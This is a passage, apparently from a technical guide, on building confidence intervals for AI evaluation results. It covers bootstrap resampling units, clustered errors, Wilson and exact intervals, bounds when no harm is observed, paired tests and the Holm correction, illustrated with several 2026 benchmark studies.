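The evaluator needs an interval as well as an average, because the average alone doesn't show how far it might be from the true value. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The *bootstrap*, a common way to build one, uses the observed data as a stand-in for the population and resamples from them many times to see how much the score varies. The evaluator can resample runs, conditions or whole scenarios, and her choice determines the estimand, the true value that the interval is for.

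### The percentile bootstrap step by step

Suppose the refund agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs of one prompt.

1. Compute the score from the original data, which here is 0.8.
2. Draw ten runs at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the score of this new set, the *resample*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically between 1,000 and 10,000.
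5. Sort the scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

In a case this simple, the evaluator can calculate the interval without simulation. Each redrawn run is a success with probability 0.8, so 0.6% of resamples contain four or fewer successes and 3.3% contain five or fewer. The 2.5th percentile of the success rate is therefore 0.5. All ten runs are successes in 10.7% of resamples, so the 97.5th percentile is 1.0. More resamples would bring a simulated interval closer to this exact one, but she would need more runs to learn anything new about the agent.

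### Different intervals from the same 50 runs

Models A and B both have an average success rate of 0.8 across five conditions, but A succeeds 80% of the time in every condition, while B always succeeds in four and always fails in the fifth. Suppose an evaluator runs each model ten times per condition, and A succeeds in exactly 8 of the 10 runs in each condition. B's success counts are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0.

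| What she redraws | Interval for A | Interval for B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, separately within each condition | 0.68 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.80 | How well does the model do in these five conditions? |
| Conditions, each with its ten runs intact | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 1.00 | How well would it do in other conditions of the same kind? |
| All 50 runs, ignoring the conditions | 0.68 to 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.90 | Neither, if the conditions matter |

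When she resamples runs within each condition, every resample has the same five conditions with ten runs each, so the score varies only through chance differences between runs. Model B's interval has zero width because all its runs within a condition have the same result. An interval built this way shows how precisely she knows the average success rate in these five conditions. If she repeated the whole test, the new score would also vary by chance, so an interval for predicting it should be about 1.4 times as wide.

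When she redraws conditions, some resamples leave out the condition that model B fails and others include it two or three times, so model B's score ranges from 0.40 to 1.00. Model A's score doesn't change, but only because its counts happen to be identical across conditions, which would occur in about one in 235 such experiments. With the more typical counts of 8, 9, 6, 9 and 8, redrawing conditions gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.88, even though model A's true rate is the same in every condition. Redrawing whole conditions already accounts for chance variation between runs, because that variation shifts each condition's observed rate. But with only five conditions to redraw, such intervals tend to be too narrow.

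Pooling the runs hides the difference between the models. Pooling would be correct if each of the 50 runs had used its own randomly chosen condition, but model B has ten runs in each of five conditions. Its pooled interval is too wide for a claim about these five conditions and too narrow for a claim about other conditions.

If a benchmark has many scenarios, the evaluator can instead redraw scenarios, each with all its conditions and runs, to estimate how well the model would do on other scenarios under the same conditions. The interval doesn't cover new conditions. With the invented variances used earlier to plan an experiment, redrawing 2,000 scenarios tested in one wording, with eight runs each, would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The correct standard error for a claim that also covers other wordings is 2.1 points.

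### One scenario and hand-picked conditions

If the benchmark has a single scenario, redrawing scenarios returns that scenario every time, and the software will report an interval of zero width however many runs there are. The data contain no information about how much scenarios differ, so this result doesn't mean the model would do equally well on others. The usual standard error formula makes the problem more obvious, because it divides by the number of scenarios minus one, which is zero. An evaluator who tests only one refund request can use her runs to report an interval for that request, but she needs a separate argument for any claim about other requests.

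Conditions present a subtler problem, because evaluators usually choose them by hand, while the bootstrap assumes they are independent random draws from the population the claim is about. Model B fails one of the five conditions on the evaluator's list, so the bootstrap treats such conditions as about a fifth of the population. If she had left that condition out, model B would have scored 1.0 with an interval of zero width. If she had added several similar conditions because she found that one interesting, model B's score would have fallen. The interval therefore depends on her choice of conditions, and the bootstrap can't correct for that.

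She can avoid the problem by treating the conditions as fixed, reporting the success rate in each one and redrawing only the runs. If she wants to generalise, she needs a random procedure for choosing conditions. For example, she could sample real messages from past passengers, or list the features that may vary and draw their values at random. An interval computed by redrawing conditions then applies to the conditions that procedure can produce.

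### Questions from a hypothetical population

Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample either. Miller deals with this by assuming that they were drawn from a hypothetical, infinite population of unseen questions. This assumption lets an evaluator use the test questions to study the underlying skill, and it gives the standard error a meaning even when the model has answered every question on the benchmark. The standard error can't show whether this population resembles the tasks that users care about.

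Miller also shows what happens when questions come in related groups, or *clusters*. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller's *clustered standard error* corrects for this. If n is the number of scores, s_i is one of them and s̄ is their average, then

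clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different scores from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. The clustered standard error is the square root of this variance. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

| Benchmark | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
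|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of the same maths problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

These figures come from real results for Anthropic's models. A standard error three times as large means that DROP's questions provide about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions.

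Repeated runs form clusters too. Miller warns against pooling K answers to each of N questions as if they were K × N independent scores. Model B's ordinary standard error, based on 50 scores, is 0.057, but clustering by condition raises it to 0.179. The ratio is the square root of ten because the ten identical runs within each condition count as one. The clustered formula gives the same spread as redrawing whole conditions, so it is an alternative to the bootstrap. However, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.45 to 1.15, which extends past the maximum success rate of 1. The bootstrap interval of 0.40 to 1.00 stays within the possible range because no resample can score above 1.

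### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that an average score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those. To bootstrap an interval for benchmark accuracy, an evaluator resamples runs within each question. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator resamples whole questions, keeping each question's runs together.

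Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually similar, but their intervals differ. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, which extra runs per question can narrow. The same interval is much too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between questions as error, although the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report that one model "beats" another needs to specify which accuracy was compared.

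Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that treats the questions as random draws. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system + ease of the question,

where p is the system's success rate on that question, and the ease of the questions follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Fitting this equation to all the results gives an estimate of each system's ability and of how much the questions vary. The evaluator then averages p over the whole distribution of questions. If a system's ability is 2 and the standard deviation of ease is 2, its success rate on a question of average ease is 0.88. Its generalized accuracy is only about 0.77, because hard questions lower the average by more than easy ones raise it.

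In Keller and colleagues' simulations and real data, well-specified mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how the questions vary, which can be wrong. For example, a normal distribution would fit model B's conditions badly, because log(p / (1 − p)) is not finite at its success rates of exactly 0 and 1. The method provides some ways to check its assumptions and can reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty for the 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned.

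The same analysis can separate variation between questions from variation within each question. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task has questions about simple tables of data, and the other tests whether models can tell if logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on individual questions in the table task than in the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. The table task therefore resembles model B, and the logic task resembles model A.

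Evaluators can also use mixed models for fixed scenarios. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeats the same prompts over several runs, with and without search, and gives each prompt its own random baseline in every regression because responses to the same prompt are related. A regression with only this random term has the same search effect for every prompt on the log-odds scale. If the effect actually differs between prompts, the interval for the average effect will usually be too narrow unless the evaluator also adds a random term for the effect.

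### A test of five schemes

In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of several ways to bootstrap repeated runs. The simulated model assigns one of four labels to each input and has a true single-run accuracy of 0.70. For each method, Indeed simulated 2,000 experiments, built an interval from 5,000 resamples in each, and counted how many intervals contained 0.70. These are the results for 200 inputs.

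| Scheme | Runs per input | Intervals containing 0.70 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs, with one run each | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Redraw inputs, keeping all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Redraw inputs, then redraw runs within each | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Redraw inputs, then pick one run from each | 5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Replace the runs with their most common label, then redraw inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 0.089 |

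Indeed recommends redrawing inputs and keeping all the runs for each one, which gave the narrowest intervals of the schemes with the right coverage. The first scheme also had the right coverage, within the simulation's margin of error, but used only a fifth of the data.

Redrawing the runs as well as the inputs counts run noise nearly twice. The observed average for each input already contains the noise from its runs, and the second draw adds (k − 1)/k of that noise again, where k is the number of runs per input. With five runs, that is an extra 80%, which should make the interval for the simulated model about 31% wider, and it did. Picking one run from each input fails for a different reason. The score averages five runs per input, but each resample uses only one, so the interval describes a noisier score than the one Indeed calculated.

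Scoring the most common label across runs fails completely as a way to estimate single-run accuracy, because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote. If a model chooses between two labels and is right 70% of the time on every input, the majority of three runs is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. An interval around 78% can be valid for the vote and still miss 70%. If the deployed system takes a majority vote, the evaluator should measure the vote's accuracy instead of single-run accuracy.

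The gaps between the schemes depend on how much the inputs differ. The inputs in Indeed's simulation differed very little, because the model's accuracy depended only on the true label and ranged from 62% to 77%. Run noise therefore made up about 97.5% of the variance in a single score. If run noise had made up half, redrawing the runs as well as the inputs would have widened the interval by only 6%, and picking one run per input would have widened it by 29% instead of more than doubling it. Indeed points out that the schemes converge as run noise becomes less important, although the majority vote still estimates a different quantity.

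Indeed then applied its preferred scheme to MMLU-Pro, comparing small models' accuracy with and without an instruction to think step by step. It ran each question five times with each prompt at temperature zero. Each resample kept a question's answers to both prompts together, so the comparison stayed paired. On mathematics, the instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 42.3 percentage points, with an interval of 39.3 to 45.1. Five runs narrowed that interval by only 3% compared with one run, because the instruction helped on largely the same questions each time. For Qwen 3 8B, the instruction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6. Most of the variation in that difference was noise between runs, so five runs narrowed the interval by 54%.

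A narrow interval doesn't show that the evaluator has measured the right thing. The instruction appeared to lower Llama 3 8B's accuracy on biology questions by 17.4 points, with an interval of 14.8 to 19.9. But Indeed could not extract an answer from 31% of the model's step-by-step responses, compared with 2% of its direct ones, and it marked these responses wrong. In most of these failures, the model acknowledged the task and said it was ready for the question. The same problem recurs in every resample of the questions, so the interval can't reveal it. Indeed also reached the models through an intermediary without fixing which provider served them, so some of what it counts as run noise may come from changes of provider.

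Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, and Indeed's simulation supports this. With 200 inputs and five runs each, a formula based on each input's average score gave intervals of almost the same width as the bootstrap, and 94.7% of them contained the true accuracy. For an average, choosing the right unit matters far more than choosing between the bootstrap and a formula. Indeed still prefers the bootstrap because it also works for scores that lack a convenient formula, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Indeed knows of no simple formula for kappa's standard error with repeated runs.

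### Redrawing samples selected for failure

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse stored memories about their users. In 200 samples, the model may bring a memory into an unrelated conversation ("cross-domain leakage"). In another 200, it may defer to a stored belief when the user needs an objective answer. Pulipaka and colleagues collected three responses to each sample from each of 18 models and counted a sample as a failure if at least one of a model's three responses was bad. They then redrew the samples 1,000 times, keeping each sample's responses together.

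The rule for combining responses again determines what the interval estimates. On cross-domain leakage, Llama-4-Maverick's failure rate was 59.0% (interval 52.0% to 65.5%), but it was 32.0% (25.0% to 38.0%) when only one response per sample was counted. The intervals don't overlap because the first is for the chance of at least one failure in three attempts and the second is for the chance of failure in one. Someone who wants to know how often users will see a bad response needs the second.

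With this rule, redrawing responses within each sample would bias the resampled failure rates downward relative to the observed rate. A sample with one bad response out of three would lose it in 8/27, or about 30%, of resamples, while a sample with no bad responses could never gain one.

The larger difficulty is how the samples were selected. Pulipaka and colleagues say their method assumes that the samples are independent and come from one common process, which would make them representative of a broader domain. But they generated the samples with a search that rewarded memories and queries that made three target models fail. They then tested the best candidates on three other models and removed weak candidates and near-duplicates, which reduced the cross-domain set from 875 to 251 before human review. In a check on five models, this filtering raised the cross-domain failure rate by about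 15 points on average, whereas the sampling margin for a rate near 50% with 200 samples is only about 7 points.

The intervals are therefore best read as covering other samples that the same search and filters would produce. They don't measure how often models misuse memories in ordinary conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-domain results partly reflect the benchmark's difficulty. The samples also may not be independent, because the search creates new ones by varying old ones. If several samples in the final set came from the same starting idea, it would be safer to resample the starting ideas and keep each idea's samples together.

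### Redrawing families of scenarios

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can protect users from rental scams, using a design close to the fixed-scenario comparisons described here. It has 20 scenario families, each with its own property, organisation and application process. Each family has five structural versions, one legitimate and four with different kinds of fraud, and each version comes in three styles, from openly suspicious to highly professional. That makes 15 conversations per family and 300 in total. Five models each read every conversation once at temperature zero, and at each step they either let the user continue or intervened.

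Conversations in the same family share most of their content, so Xu and colleagues resampled whole families 10,000 times, keeping all 15 conversations in each family together. They used the same draws for every model so that comparisons between models stayed paired. The next table compares some of their intervals with those from the ordinary formula, which assumes that conversations are independent.

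| Result | Observed | Redrawing families | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o intervened in legitimate cases | 12 of 60 | 5.0–40.0% | 10–30% |
| GPT-4o intervened in scams | 133 of 240 | 44.6–66.7% | 49–62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini intervened in scams | 120 of 240 | 44.6–55.4% | 44–56% |

Resampling whole families instead of individual conversations makes GPT-4o's interval for legitimate cases nearly twice as wide. The wider interval is exactly what would result if GPT-4o had intervened in all three styles of four families and never in the other 16. In that case, the 60 conversations would provide only 20 independent pieces of evidence.

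GPT-4.1-mini's interval, by contrast, is slightly narrower than the one that assumes independence. The model intervened in all 60 scams that redirected the user's payment or documents, but in 16 to 25 of the 60 scams in each of the other three kinds. Every family contains all four kinds, so resampling families keeps the mix the same. The formula that assumes independence treats the mix as random, so it counts the differences between kinds as error. Resampling the correct unit can therefore make an interval wider or narrower.

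Xu and colleagues say that their intervals describe variation across the families they constructed and do not guarantee anything about deployment. They also recalculated the results with each family removed in turn, and found that the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B depended more on particular families than the other models' results did. Even the 20 families may not be fully independent, because they involve only 12 organisations, and one estate agency appears in three of them.

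Results can change a lot outside the sampled population. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues applied the same design to 100 conversations about job offers. Qwen2.5-7B intervened in none of the 240 rental scams, with an interval of 0% to 0%, but in 90% of the job scams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly intervened in 1.7% of legitimate rental conversations, with an interval of 0% to 5%, but in 85% of legitimate job conversations.

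## Intervals with few runs, rare outcomes and many comparisons

A bootstrap can only redraw outcomes the evaluator has already seen, which is why Qwen2.5-7B's interval in the rental-scam test was 0% to 0%. Similarly, if the refund agent succeeds in all ten runs of a cell, every resample contains ten successes and the interval is [1, 1], as if the agent could never fail. But an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 would succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time.

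The textbook formula also gives an interval of zero width when every run succeeds. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate, p̂. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs, so it is zero when p̂ is 1.

### Three intervals that work for ten runs

The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

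[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For ten successes in ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval is (1.192 ± 0.192)/1.384, or 0.72 to 1. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the middle of the interval is a weighted average of the observed success rate p̂ and 1/2. It is the rate the evaluator would have observed with about four extra runs, half of them successes.

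The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. For ten successes in ten runs, its lower end is the success rate p at which that result would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving p^10 = 0.025 gives 0.69, so the interval is 0.69 to 1. The method's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

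The third option is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates she considers plausible before the test. If she considers all rates equally plausible, her updated distribution after s successes in n runs, the *posterior*, is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). For ten successes in ten runs, it is Beta(11, 1), which gives a probability of p^11 that the rate is below p. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval from 0.715 to 0.998. Cutting from both ends always excludes a rate of exactly 1, so an evaluator who thinks the agent may be perfect can instead keep the top 95% of the distribution, which runs from 0.76 to 1.

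The last column of the next table shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 0.9 and the evaluator ran the agent ten times.

| Method | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Coverage at a true rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 65% |
| Textbook formula | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 65% |
| Wilson | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 93% |
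| Beta posterior | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 93% |
| Exact | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 99% |

None of the methods has exactly 95% coverage here, because ten runs can produce only eleven different counts.

For scores that still need a bootstrap, Anglin proposes adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. With ten successes in ten trials, the interval is then 0.75 to 1.

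### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The textbook formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Miller prefers formulas to the bootstrap because of this theorem, provided the benchmark has a "large number of questions".

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many important benchmarks don't meet this condition. Careful expert-written tests are expensive, so they often have only tens or hundreds of questions, and large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the textbook formula gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that extended below 0 or above 1.

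To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They built intervals by each method, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap, and counted how many contained the true rate. Intervals from the textbook formula and the bootstrap contained the true rate too rarely in small datasets. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. With ten questions, the same set-up implies average coverage of about 77%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size, and the exact interval was too wide.

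The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the two match, Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions and fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. With little data, a mismatched prior could make the Bayesian intervals too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the textbook formula.

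Two later studies give further evidence against the textbook formula and the bootstrap. Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 with fixed true rates from 0.5 to 0.95. When the true rate was high and the sample was smaller than 50, the formula's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 95% when the true rate was 0.95. The Wilson and exact intervals did much better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested 12 success rates from 0.02 to 0.98, along with small samples drawn from real benchmark results. He recommends the Wilson interval for scores of 1 or 0 and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples smaller than 100.

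Switching to the Wilson interval doesn't help if the evaluator treats related runs as independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, with a different success rate for each group. At small sample sizes, the bootstrap, Wilson and exact intervals all had the wrong coverage, as did intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage throughout. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models' reasoning in games, compares Wilson intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole cells. The bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide for individual models and 7.6 times as wide for all models pooled.

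Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for grouped data, but Anglin describes one. The evaluator replaces n in the Wilson formula with an *effective sample size*,

n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)),

where B is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. She then multiplies the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the value that replaces 1.96 when there are few groups. Suppose she runs five randomly chosen wordings ten times each, observes 40 successes and estimates ρ at 0.5. The 50 runs count as 9.1, or 4.5 after the second adjustment. The Wilson interval widens from 0.67–0.89 to 0.36–0.97. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, a closely related adjusted interval had 94.7% coverage.

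Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions. With few questions, only the Bayesian intervals for the difference between the models had adequate coverage. Arawjo disagrees about which method is best. In his simulations, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than their paired Bayesian method, which also got worse above about 125 questions. None of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage on paired data of this kind, even with 100 questions.

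Both sides are right about the data they have in mind. If an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 independent runs, the textbook interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and the Wilson interval is 77.4% to 82.4%, so Miller's advice works well. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. But a cell in a fixed-scenario test often has between five and fifty runs, and the evaluator should then use the Wilson, exact or Beta interval. Both sides also agree that the bootstrap offers no advantage for a simple average.

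The number of runs that counts as "large" also depends on the success rate, which is why Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold. A harmful outcome with a true rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 runs. If it never occurs, the textbook interval has zero width despite the large sample.

### When no harmful outcome occurs

Suppose the refund agent never leaks another passenger's details in 100 runs of one prompt. If its true leak rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, so a leak rate of about 3% is still compatible with the data. This figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the whole 5% chance of error is that the true rate is above it. The upper end of the two-sided exact 95% interval is 3.6%.

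For larger n, the one-sided bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Runs with no harmful outcome | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound from 100 runs of one prompt applies only to the condition tested. The agent might leak details much more often if the passenger claims to be a relative or a tool returns an error. If the evaluator instead runs ten conditions ten times each and sees no leaks, she can still bound the average rate over those conditions at 3%, but the rate in any one of them could be as high as 26%.

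Safety benchmarks usually run many different prompts instead of repeating one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that such a benchmark would produce no harmful outputs from a model with a given true rate of harm. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than in any of the eight benchmarks the study reviewed. At a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough. These figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent, and they describe an average over prompts of the same kind.

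If the prompts are related, the evaluator should count independent groups of prompts rather than individual prompts. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened in 240 rental scams. If those scams were independent, the upper bound on its true intervention rate would be 1.2%. Counting each of the 20 scenario families once gives a more cautious bound of 14%.

### An interval for the difference

Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs with the original wording and 5 of 10 with the new one. The Wilson intervals are 0.49 to 0.94 and 0.24 to 0.76. These overlap, but overlap doesn't show whether the wordings differ. With 80 and 66 successes in 100 runs each, the intervals still overlap, at 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.56 to 0.75, but the interval for the difference in success rates is 0.02 to 0.26, which excludes zero.

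Overlap is too strict a test because it adds the two margins of error together. The two estimates are independent, so their errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the difference is

√(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂).

For rates of 8 of 10 and 5 of 10, the observed difference is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.202. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.70. Bowyer and colleagues mention a better method for small samples, Newcombe's *hybrid score interval*, which combines the ends of the two Wilson intervals and gives −0.11 to 0.60. A Bayesian evaluator can draw many pairs of rates from the two Beta posteriors and subtract one rate from the other in each pair. With uniform priors, the first rate is higher in 91% of pairs.

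These results don't show that the agent is robust to the new wording. The data are compatible with no effect and with a fall of more than half. To claim robustness, the evaluator should first decide how large a difference is acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If both true rates are 0.8, she needs about 490 runs per condition for a margin of ±0.05.

If a language model judged the runs, the difference may also come from the judge. Arawjo simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores and found too many false positives. For pass/fail scores, closer agreement between the judge and human raters reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. He recommends *prediction-powered inference*, in which people score a random subset of the runs and the evaluator uses their scores to estimate and remove the judge's bias.

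### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| True success rates | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
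| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With ten runs per condition, the evaluator would miss even a fall from 80% to 50% about two-thirds of the time.

Miller gives a similar formula for two models that answer the same questions, with ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B in place of the square brackets. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' true success rates, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average run variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per question. In Miller's example, run noise is zero and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. However, Miller derives ω² from two variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which give 1/12, so the correct number is about 730 questions.

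### When runs can be paired

If the evaluator runs 40 scenarios once in each of two wordings, she can pair the results by scenario, which keeps differences in difficulty between scenarios out of the comparison. If she runs one scenario ten times in each wording, pairing the runs by number would be arbitrary, because the third run of one wording has no special connection with the third run of the other. Using the same random seed for both runs usually doesn't help much, because the new wording changes the token probabilities and the responses soon diverge. She can pair runs within a scenario if they share something randomly generated, such as a database or list.

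Suppose the results for the 40 scenarios are as follows.

| | Reworded: success | Reworded: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original: success | 24 | 8 |
| Original: failure | 2 | 6 |

The success rates are 80% and 65%. Ignoring the pairing gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.34 for the difference. The ordinary paired formula gives a narrower interval, from just above zero to 0.30. The Bonett-Price formula, which Arawjo recommends for paired scores of 1 or 0, adds one imaginary scenario to each of the two cells where the outcomes differ. Its interval of −0.01 to 0.30 includes zero, so the apparently significant result depended on the less reliable formula.

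*McNemar's test* uses only the ten scenarios whose outcomes differ. If the wording had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference. The mid-p variant, which Arawjo recommends, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For an 8–2 split, it gives a p-value of 0.065, which agrees with the Bonett-Price interval.

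An evaluator who has only published averages can't pair models' answers question by question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) therefore had to treat the answers as independent when comparing nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. This probably made the tests too cautious, because some questions are hard for every model.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the evaluator compares twenty changed conditions with the base version, and none of the changes has any effect. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Because the tests share the same base runs, the chance is somewhat different but still far above 5%.

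The *Holm correction* keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related.

1. Sort the twenty p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025.
3. If it is at or below that threshold, compare the next with 0.05/19, the one after with 0.05/18, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and treat that result and all the later ones as not significant.

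If the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0026, 0.004 and 0.03, the first two pass. The third is above 0.05/18, or 0.0028, so the procedure stops there. Without a correction, all four would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.0025 for every test, so only the first would pass.

Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. By the normal approximation, the uncorrected p-values for these three gaps are between 0.017 and 0.029, so each gap would have looked significant if tested alone.

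Arawjo recommends two less cautious procedures for comparing every pair of conditions. *Shaffer's procedure* uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible. For example, if conditions A and B differ, a third condition can't equal both. This procedure has no advantage over Holm's when the evaluator only compares each condition with the base version, because any combination of those results is possible. The *Romano-Wolf procedure* uses resampling to estimate how strongly the tests are related, and Arawjo recommends it only for samples of at least 30.

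The correction must cover every comparison the evaluator could have reported. If she looks at the results of twenty conditions and then tests the best against the worst, the correction must cover all 190 pairs she could have chosen.

Intervals need a similar adjustment if they are all to contain their true values at once. For twenty independent cells, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.7% to give 95% confidence in the whole set. At that level, the Wilson interval for ten successes in ten runs starts at 0.52 instead of 0.72.

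Testing many conditions raises the number of runs each one needs. To distinguish 80% from 70% with 80% power at Holm's strictest threshold for twenty tests, the evaluator needs about 550 runs per condition instead of 290. If she chooses three conditions in advance and tests only those, she needs about 390.

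## Two studies that used both designs

Two studies from 2026 apply both designs to recent models. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents 191 tasks and ran each task five times. Mikaelson and colleagues used a single choice between a gamble and a sure payment for their stability test, and collected hundreds of answers to each version of it. Rewording still affected many of the agents, but it made almost no difference to three of the four frontier models tested on the gamble.

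### Agents on web and airline tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the validation set of GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files before giving a short answer. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys, so the main results use only the other 26.

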